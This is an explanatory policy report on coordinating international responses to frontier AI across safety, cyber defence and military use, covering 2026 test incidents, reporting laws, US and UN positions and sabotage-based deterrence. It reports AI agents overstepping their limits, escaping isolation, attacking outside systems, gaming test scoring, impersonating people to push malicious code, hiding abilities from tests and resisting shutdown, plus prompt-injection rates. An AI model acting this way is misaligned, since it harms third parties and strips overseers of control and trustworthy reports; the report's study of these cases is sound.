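# Coordinating an international response to advanced AI: safety, cyber defence and military use

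## What governments are trying to coordinate, and why

Governments are trying to agree on how to handle the cross-border dangers created by frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, but people in nearly every country use them or are affected by them. Governments have discussed these dangers at dedicated summits since 2023, at the United Nations and in bilateral talks. As of 6 December 2026, shortly before G20 leaders meet in Miami, no global treaty limits what developers may build or test.

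Governments are discussing AI systems that their makers may not be able to control, AI that attacks or defends computer networks, and AI in weapons and military command.

### Three problems that can share one model

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI systems can go wrong well before that point. In August 2026 Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), drew a lesson from an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user too early. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The harm was trivial, but the assistant had completed its task in a way its user had not approved, as did the AI systems in the larger cases of 2026.

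An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google had caught hackers who used a large language model to discover a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google warned the affected company and stopped the operation before it did damage. An engineer with the same model could have found the flaw first and repaired it. Diplomats call such technology "dual use" because it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A ban on the harmful uses therefore tends to block the peaceful ones too.

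Concerns about military AI include autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or advises commanders. States still dispute how much human control over weapons is required, but they can start from some existing law. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* covers a state's responsibility for wrongful use, and for failing to ensure, while developing or buying a system, that it complies with international law.

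One general-purpose model can raise all of these problems. Suppose a defence ministry licenses a model that can write software and carry out long tasks unsupervised. The model can search for flaws in the ministry's own networks or an adversary's. If officers also let it rank targets, a tendency that looked in testing like a shortcut on a coding exercise could affect which targets the military chooses. But some problems need separate agreements. An agreement on frontier training wouldn't cover a cheap drone that homes in on a vehicle, because the drone needs no frontier model. Banning the drone also wouldn't stop a software agent from breaking into a hospital's systems.

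### The test incidents of 2026

Before they release a new model, developers test how well it can hack. They run it as an agent, working through many steps on its own, and switch off filters that would block dangerous behaviour in the public version, to measure the most it can do. In 2026, several of these tests reached real outside systems.

The largest case began at OpenAI in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Many agents had mistakenly been given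 exercises with no solution, and the attackers seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts. Their counts are estimates because they relied heavily on AI tools that they call often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public details from the text.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI came forward five days later. According to a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed the attack.

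Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April. It notified them on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and published an alignment assessment of why the models had behaved as they did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

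The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it mostly blamed the set-up, because testers had told the models they were in a closed simulation while a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. By September it judged that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents or hidden what they did.

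Meta confirmed a similar intrusion in August, CTV News reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. In September, Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Google had known since July. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these events, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Google saw no need to tell the public because the model had caused no harm and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Willison's list also includes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and found traces of OpenAI agents on its sites only after it went looking.

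Governments run such tests too. In Britain, the state-run AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and studies their risks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs. In late July, ten of them led to action against real people or organisations. Of 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, found no resulting harm, and informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and the users the agent had contacted. The incident crossed borders, since a British public body was testing American companies' models and the attack took place on an American platform.

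In the case that most plainly crossed a border, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal on 19 June. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

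Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

### Which government had to tell which?

Probably none had to. The existing duties fall mainly on organisations that suffer a breach and on companies that build models.

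Under EU and British data protection law, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must tell its regulator, within 72 hours where feasible. HSF Kramer point out that this holds whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. The EU's NIS2 directive on network security also requires an early warning within 24 hours for significant incidents. But these deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so a duty of this kind would not have led them to report.

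A duty on the developer could close that gap, and some US states have begun to impose one. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model used deception against its developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring that out, and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. That increase in risk is hard to show for an attack that injured nobody.

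The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission could not enforce this requirement until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Whether an intrusion counts as a serious incident depends on its consequences.

Under all these rules, companies give information to a public authority. Sharing that information with another country is largely optional. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential material with outside countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and Arnold and Llerena urge the US government to use this provision. They also note that some US state laws restrict what the states may share.

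General international law also forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments disagree on whether this duty of due diligence is binding in cyberspace or only a voluntary norm, and some lawyers argue that a patchwork of other protective duties applies either way. Even if the duty is binding, whether a state has breached it depends heavily on what its government knew, and in the Medicare case the company itself took weeks to find out. AISI is more exposed, because international law treats the acts of a state body as acts of the state. How that principle applies to an agent that exceeds its task is untested.

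### Why one government cannot settle it alone

Even with a perfect reporting law, Australia could still depend on a company in California to search the company's own records. This is why specialists on AI agents at Just Security, a law and policy forum, are interested in cross-border rules. They expect cross-border harms to be frequent once companies deploy agents at scale.

Models cross borders as easily as attacks do. When staff at Hugging Face, an American company, tried to analyse the July attack by American models, leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders. The staff finished the analysis with an openly downloadable model, which Goryachev identifies as GLM 5.2 from the Beijing lab Z.ai. Hardware also depends on several countries. An advanced AI chip may be designed in the United States, made in Taiwan with Dutch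 machinery, and run in a data centre in a fourth country.

Restraint is even harder to coordinate. If one state makes its developers delay a model until it is safer, those developers bear the cost, and a rival's developers may take the customers or the military lead. The careful state's citizens also remain exposed to the rival's failures. HSF Kramer's lawyers conclude that an agreement to withhold capabilities or pause development works only if the whole industry joins internationally, and in July they saw no sign that it would.

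That argument does not apply to every safety measure. A state that requires its laboratories to isolate their tests properly benefits immediately, whatever other states do. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. Governments could therefore have addressed a good part of the 2026 problems domestically.

### How deep cooperation can go

Governments can share information, adopt common standards, agree on limits to what anyone may do, or add verification, which lets each party check that the others are keeping to those limits. Deeper coordination requires a state to give up more of its secrecy and freedom of action. The examples below include both existing practices and proposals.

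| | Loss of control and safety | Cyber attack and defence | Weapons and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing information** | A government tells others that agents under test have entered outside systems | Cyber agencies warn each other of a newly found software flaw | A state gives notice of a military test that a rival could misread |
| **Common standards** | Laboratories isolate hacking tests in the same way | Companies report serious breaches by the same deadline | Armed forces apply the same legal review before adopting a weapon |
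| **Agreed limits** | Developers train no model above a set amount of compute (processing power) until it passes safety tests | States do not attack each other's power grids in peacetime | People, and never an AI system, decide on the use of nuclear weapons |
| **Verified limits** | Inspectors check a data centre's records against the compute limit | Outside investigators examine logs after an alleged violation | Inspectors examine whether a weapon can fire without an operator's order |

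The information shared about AI incidents can be very limited. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a public incident monitor. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an AI-generated summary with a notice that it does not represent members' official views. The monitor makes known events easier to find, but it could not have told the Australian government in June about a breach that nobody had yet noticed.

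An incident channel would do more. This is an agreed line through which governments, such as those of the US and China, tell each other about dangerous AI events. It is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival may own. Hugging Face didn't know for days who had attacked it. If the target had been a defence ministry, its officials would have had to guess whether a foreign state was behind the intrusion, unless the developer's government could call and tell them.

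Agreements also differ in legal force. A binding agreement creates duties under international law for the states that join it, while a non-binding one only states an intention. An example of the second kind is the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments can conclude non-binding agreements quickly, without a vote in parliament, and drop them just as quickly. A treaty is harder to leave, but it does not bind states that never join, and someone still has to detect violations.

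States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. This helps keep military powers in the talks, because others cannot outvote them, but it also lets the most reluctant of them determine how fast the talks move.

Governments and their advisers hold four views on where to begin. Supporters of national control want each state to regulate its own developers and build its own defences, because they expect global rules to restrain careful states but not their rivals. Supporters of the UN route think every country should help write the rules, because the dangers can reach every country. A third camp would start with an agreement between the United States and China, because limits on frontier AI would achieve little without the two states whose companies build most of it. A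 fourth would have a smaller group of willing states begin now and let the rest join later. That group would include middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with diplomatic or technical influence.

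## The case for national control without global rules

The United States is the most powerful supporter of national control, under which governments cooperate only by choice. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the case in New Delhi in February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He "totally" rejected global governance, but he thought people would trust AI only if governments protected the public interest. He wanted them to regulate it sector by sector, by updating existing laws.

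### Why supporters distrust global rules

People in different countries want different things from AI, so Kratsios wants its governance to follow the "particular needs and interests of particular people". Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international secretariat. Kratsios also fears that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that AI will be used for tyranny. He cites nuclear power as a warning because he thinks the world left its benefits unrealised for decades.

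This reasoning works well for harms confined to one country, such as biased lending decisions by a bank's software. It works badly for the Medicare breach because Australians, who can vote out their own prime minister, had no say in how a Californian company monitored its agents.

Supporters also worry about who would write the global rules. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the White House does not want transnational organisations to set standards that Russia and China could shape. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats China's AI diplomacy at the UN as a direct threat to the American lead. The worry is reasonable, since China has a veto in the Security Council and support from many members of the General Assembly. But staying away is also a risk. Axios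 (2025) warned after the 2025 General Assembly that the United States might be outside any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster.

Speed is another argument for national control. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it, but developers keep getting more performance out of the same compute. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law. A treaty among nearly 200 states would be much harder to amend, especially if some of them benefited from the outdated version.

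Finally, supporters expect a lead held by democracies to offer better protection than a rival's promises. The leading state can build defences first, and in principle it can slow down when a model looks dangerous without losing its lead.

### What Washington asked for in 2026

Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. On 23 September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI, he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On this view, governments may talk as long as the talks don't acquire authority over anyone. A State Department official had taken a similar position in June, when Nextgov reported that the department saw value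 in coordinating on "real-world harms".

Others at the meeting disagreed. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were "lonely" in wanting faster development without ground rules from governments. Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was itself divided even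 as it asked the world to follow its policy.

Trump maintained this position in Shenzhen in November, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's government has still been willing to deal with Beijing on the narrower issue of AI incidents.

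American officials offer other countries American technology in place of common rules. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged partners to seek "innovation sovereignty". According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that a country should measure its sovereignty by what it can contribute to future breakthroughs and need not own every layer of the supply chain. Kratsios had made much the same offer in New Delhi, where he announced financing and technical volunteers for countries that import American AI systems.

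For most countries, national control would mean national rules for systems built abroad, which the supplier can withdraw. In 2026 the American administration imposed an embargo on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that even a short embargo treated allies as adversaries and gave them a reason to look for other suppliers. Governments that accept the American argument for sovereignty might reasonably decide to depend less on America.

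### What G20 ministers accepted

Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted innovation ministers from the G20, a group of major economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. A White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that governments cite its agreed language when they act at home, so a sentence against new bodies would have been useful.

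Neither the G20 ministers' joint statement nor the accompanying Carolina Principles contains the promise Washington wanted, to avoid new national or international oversight bodies. The ministers instead want each member to make its own policy, and to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". They also left room for international discussions.

The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a list of aims, and ministers agreed that members should apply them flexibly. Several of the aims do match the American position:

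- Members aim to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies "where appropriate".
- They aim to focus new regulation on novel problems that existing law cannot adequately address.
- When they judge a rule, they aim to consider what people lose if a useful technology arrives late or never.
- They aim to promote international cooperation, on a voluntary basis.

The joint statement covers more topics, including public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. Ministers affirmed that consumers will decide through free market competition which AI models suit them best. They also promised to identify and address unnecessary trade barriers, such as involuntary technology transfer and needless data localisation, both of which American companies have long complained about in China. Neither document mentions loss of control, AI incidents or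 weapons.

China accepted all of this. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, used the meeting to back the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards. This did not contradict the text, which lets members join whatever international discussions they like. China's government has always insisted on its own sovereignty, so it gave up little by endorsing everyone's. In a companion text published by the G20 Research Group, members even acknowledged "the importance of international cooperation".

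Lutnick said afterwards that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). That count is inexact, because the G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and Trump had announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit. The statement was made on behalf of ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Some press accounts also overstated its content. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* reported that ministers had called on countries to refrain from rules that hinder innovation, when they had only observed that outdated or inflexible rules can restrict it. Kratsios was more precise, telling the meeting that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reported in *ABD'den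 G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*.

The Carolina Principles also allow more AI safety regulation than their sponsor may have intended. Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new regulation, because nobody had designed aviation rules for large-scale drone delivery. The same reasoning applies to the July attack on Hugging Face, which arguably fell outside the incident-reporting laws of three American states. A government that wanted to require developers to report escaped agents could cite the principles.

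### Chips, model tests and their limits

If states don't agree on common limits, they need other ways to restrain a rival. The main American tool is export controls on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls have an effect because few companies can make the chips or the equipment. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the best chips must use more of the weaker ones, at greater cost, or train smaller models.

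Successive US governments have used export controls inconsistently. Trump repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which had also capped exports to many friendly countries, and Kratsios told his Indian hosts that it had put them in a second tier. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Controls that the president can trade away are a weak basis for a long-term strategy, though some officials value them partly as a bargaining chip.

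Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting access to data centres in third countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Beijing laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This is one company's expectation for the extreme case. Enforcing the rule also depends on data-centre operators knowing who their customers really are.

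National testing is the second tool. The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Such a body can also test foreign models if their developers publish them. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. A government can act on such a finding without other countries' agreement, for instance by keeping the model out of its own offices. But it cannot test a model that a foreign laboratory keeps to itself, as laboratories do with the most capable models for at least their early months.

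### Deterrence by sabotage

Export controls slow a rival but do not stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state might stop a rival without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

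Suppose state A is close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. State B has good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. If A keeps control of the AI, A may gain overwhelming power over B, and if A loses control, the resulting catastrophe may reach B as well.

B threatens A's AI project, rather than its cities as in nuclear deterrence. B would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the model's training or hackers disrupt a data centre's power or cooling. If that failed, B could strike the data centre with missiles. B would act if A sought sole control of superintelligence. The most alarming sign would be a project that hands AI research over to AI systems, which might then improve their successors faster than people could follow. B would leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

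*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state building advanced AI should believe a rival's threat to sabotage the project, because the rival's survival may be at stake and sabotage costs little compared with the project it would ruin. Large data centres are exposed. Burying one would take an estimated three to five times as long as building it above ground, and would not protect it from hackers or insiders. Each state can threaten the other in this way, so neither should expect to win by a sudden dash. *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that the superpowers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments spell out the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities and consider AI-assisted inspections.

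The analogy with nuclear weapons fails in an important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on intelligence about someone else's research.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers in 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies may watch the wrong signs, because a laboratory can advance through better algorithms as well as more chips. Deterrence fails if they miss a real project, and they may start a conflict if they mistakenly believe they have found one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja responded to earlier doubts of this kind by arguing that AI projects are easy to spy on, since they involve many people using ordinary phones and office software.

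A capable intelligence service can probably read a laboratory's messages, but those messages may not tell it enough. OpenAI itself learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only from the victim, so a spy who had read every email at OpenAI that week might not have known about it either.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted the comparison with mutual assured destruction and warned that preventive attacks could cause escalation and threaten stability. A missile aimed at an American or Chinese data centre would land on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states have many quieter options and would try those first. Those options carry less risk of escalation, but quiet sabotage deters nobody if it goes unnoticed or looks like an accident. Deterrence would then depend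 on the threat of open attack, which is what the RAND analysts fear.

Critics who are also alarmed about superintelligence have concentrated on the threshold for intervening. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to superintelligence development, argued in *Refining MAIM* that the scheme needs clearer and earlier red lines. Nobody knows how far a project can go before it is too late to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja regard some vagueness as normal in deterrence, and think states can clarify the lines by talking to each other. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because a voluntary moratorium that nobody could verify would collapse, and an open race would produce the same threats with less warning.

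The threshold is the hardest of these problems, because rivals who agreed on a red line would still have to recognise when a project had crossed it.

### Does a lead buy safety?

A lead in AI protects people only if the leader uses the extra time to make its models safer. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and finds that its newest model evades its monitors. It could stop for five months to look for the cause and still be ahead. If it keeps training instead, it will reach more dangerous models sooner without understanding them any better.

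The real lead is probably not much longer than that. In late 2026 the best openly downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and Geo News described them as increasingly capable by comparison. A few months is enough to isolate hacking tests properly or repair a batch of known software flaws, but nobody knows whether it is enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

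A national lead also doesn't give any one company time to pause, since its closest competitor may be another American company a few weeks behind. Only the government could make them all slow down together. Xinhua reported that Altman told the Security Council companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. A government that believed in national control could write that condition into its own law without asking Beijing or the UN. But Gold described the current administration, which argues for a national lead, as wanting faster development without ground rules.

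The leading state would also have to guard its models, because a rival that stole one could catch up almost immediately. And if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about deterrence, a growing lead is dangerous, because the closer one state comes to superintelligence, the more reason its rivals have to sabotage the project.

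## The case for working through the United Nations

Most governments have no lead in AI to protect and no frontier laboratory to regulate, so they live with whatever the United States, China and a few companies decide. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" and warned that they and ordinary people would lose influence over AI the longer it developed without common rules (UN News, 2026).

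Guterres and, officially, the Chinese government support working through the UN. New York University researchers Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead.

### Why include countries that build no frontier models?

One reason to work through the United Nations is that poorer countries also bear the risks of AI. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, Australia had a cyber security coordinator, an AI Safety Institute and a prime minister who could complain to Sam Altman. A poorer country might have none of these. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that the global South is disproportionately exposed because it relies on foreign software and has little capacity to limit the damage.

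Supporters also argue that rules made by a few states lack legitimacy. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A UN trade agency counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

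The third argument is that a state has little reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing. If the United States, China and Europe capped the compute that developers may use to train a model, a country outside the agreement could invite developers to build there with cheap power and no cap.

For now, few countries could make that offer. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The leading states also control most of the chip supply, so they could probably enforce a cap on frontier training without other countries' consent.

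The argument is stronger for misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, people in any country can run it and remove its safeguards. Criminals can then operate from any state that does not enforce the rules.

### What the General Assembly created

World leaders promised two new UN bodies on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly set them up 11 months later in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, so no government, including the US government, insisted on recording its opposition.

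The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The United Nations (2026) counted more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel. Two of its members come from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Security Council in September, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

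SpaceDaily compared the Panel's intended role to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The comparison is loose, because governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, whereas the AI Panel controls its own text. Governments therefore cannot weaken the AI Panel's findings, but they also have less reason to feel committed to them.

The Panel may summarise and analyse existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs. It has no power to test models or demand a company's records. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Even so, the Panel's report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between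 developers, governments and scientists. This is close to a recommendation, and one that people might expect from a UN body.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It cannot adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after the New York meeting.

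The resolution's preamble confines the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", so the Panel left out autonomous weapons and military uses of chemical and biological technology. Guterres still called for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the first Dialogue.

This limit is awkward for general-purpose models, because the Panel can report how well a model finds flaws in software but cannot discuss how an army would use the same model.

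### What the scientists found

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Panel's 40 members broadly agreed, though none had to endorse every point.

The Panel found that companies know far more about their models than anyone who tries to check them. Developers largely design the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent testing of the kind that medicines and aircraft go through, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

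The tests are also becoming harder to trust, because a model may have memorised the answers during training, or may recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability.

The findings on cyber risk are more concrete. In the spring of 2026, developers gave selected organisations early access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws. Within weeks the models had found many previously unknown ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

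A repaired browser protects users everywhere, but a government outside the chosen group could not use these models to search its own systems for flaws. A company, usually a foreign one, had decided who was in the group. The Panel also warned that AI agents are easy targets. Attackers made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

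On loss of control, the Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some do not. AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. These experiments often use contrived situations, so they are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it. The Panel worries more fundamentally that overseers have no reliable way to notice when a model is hiding its abilities or aims. Developers also use AI to write much of their new code, which may speed up progress and make control even harder. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

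The incidents that came to light over the following weeks, such as the attack on Hugging Face, supported much of this. They also show how little a panel can discover by reviewing published research. The Medicare breach happened 12 days before the report came out, but the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

The Panel can give a government with no AI laboratory the same scientific summary that the American and Chinese governments have. It also shows that American, Chinese and Russian scientists can broadly agree on what nobody yet knows how to control.

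### What governments discussed in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after six months of consultations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of countries at over 100.

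The co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
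- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to convene.

This summary by two ambassadors is not binding. Governments can easily accept these points because none of them requires a particular state or company to do anything.

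Critics of the UN route expect this sort of result from an agenda so broad. The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects, from safe AI and human rights to open-source software. Diplomats had anticipated the problem. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which participants agreed that the agenda had to be selective and warned against duplicating other forums.

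In Geneva, Guterres's priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. He added a child safety pledge and a call for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. Two other large UN technology gatherings took place the same week, and a new commission of presidents and technology executives met for the first time. The commission made connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline its priority.

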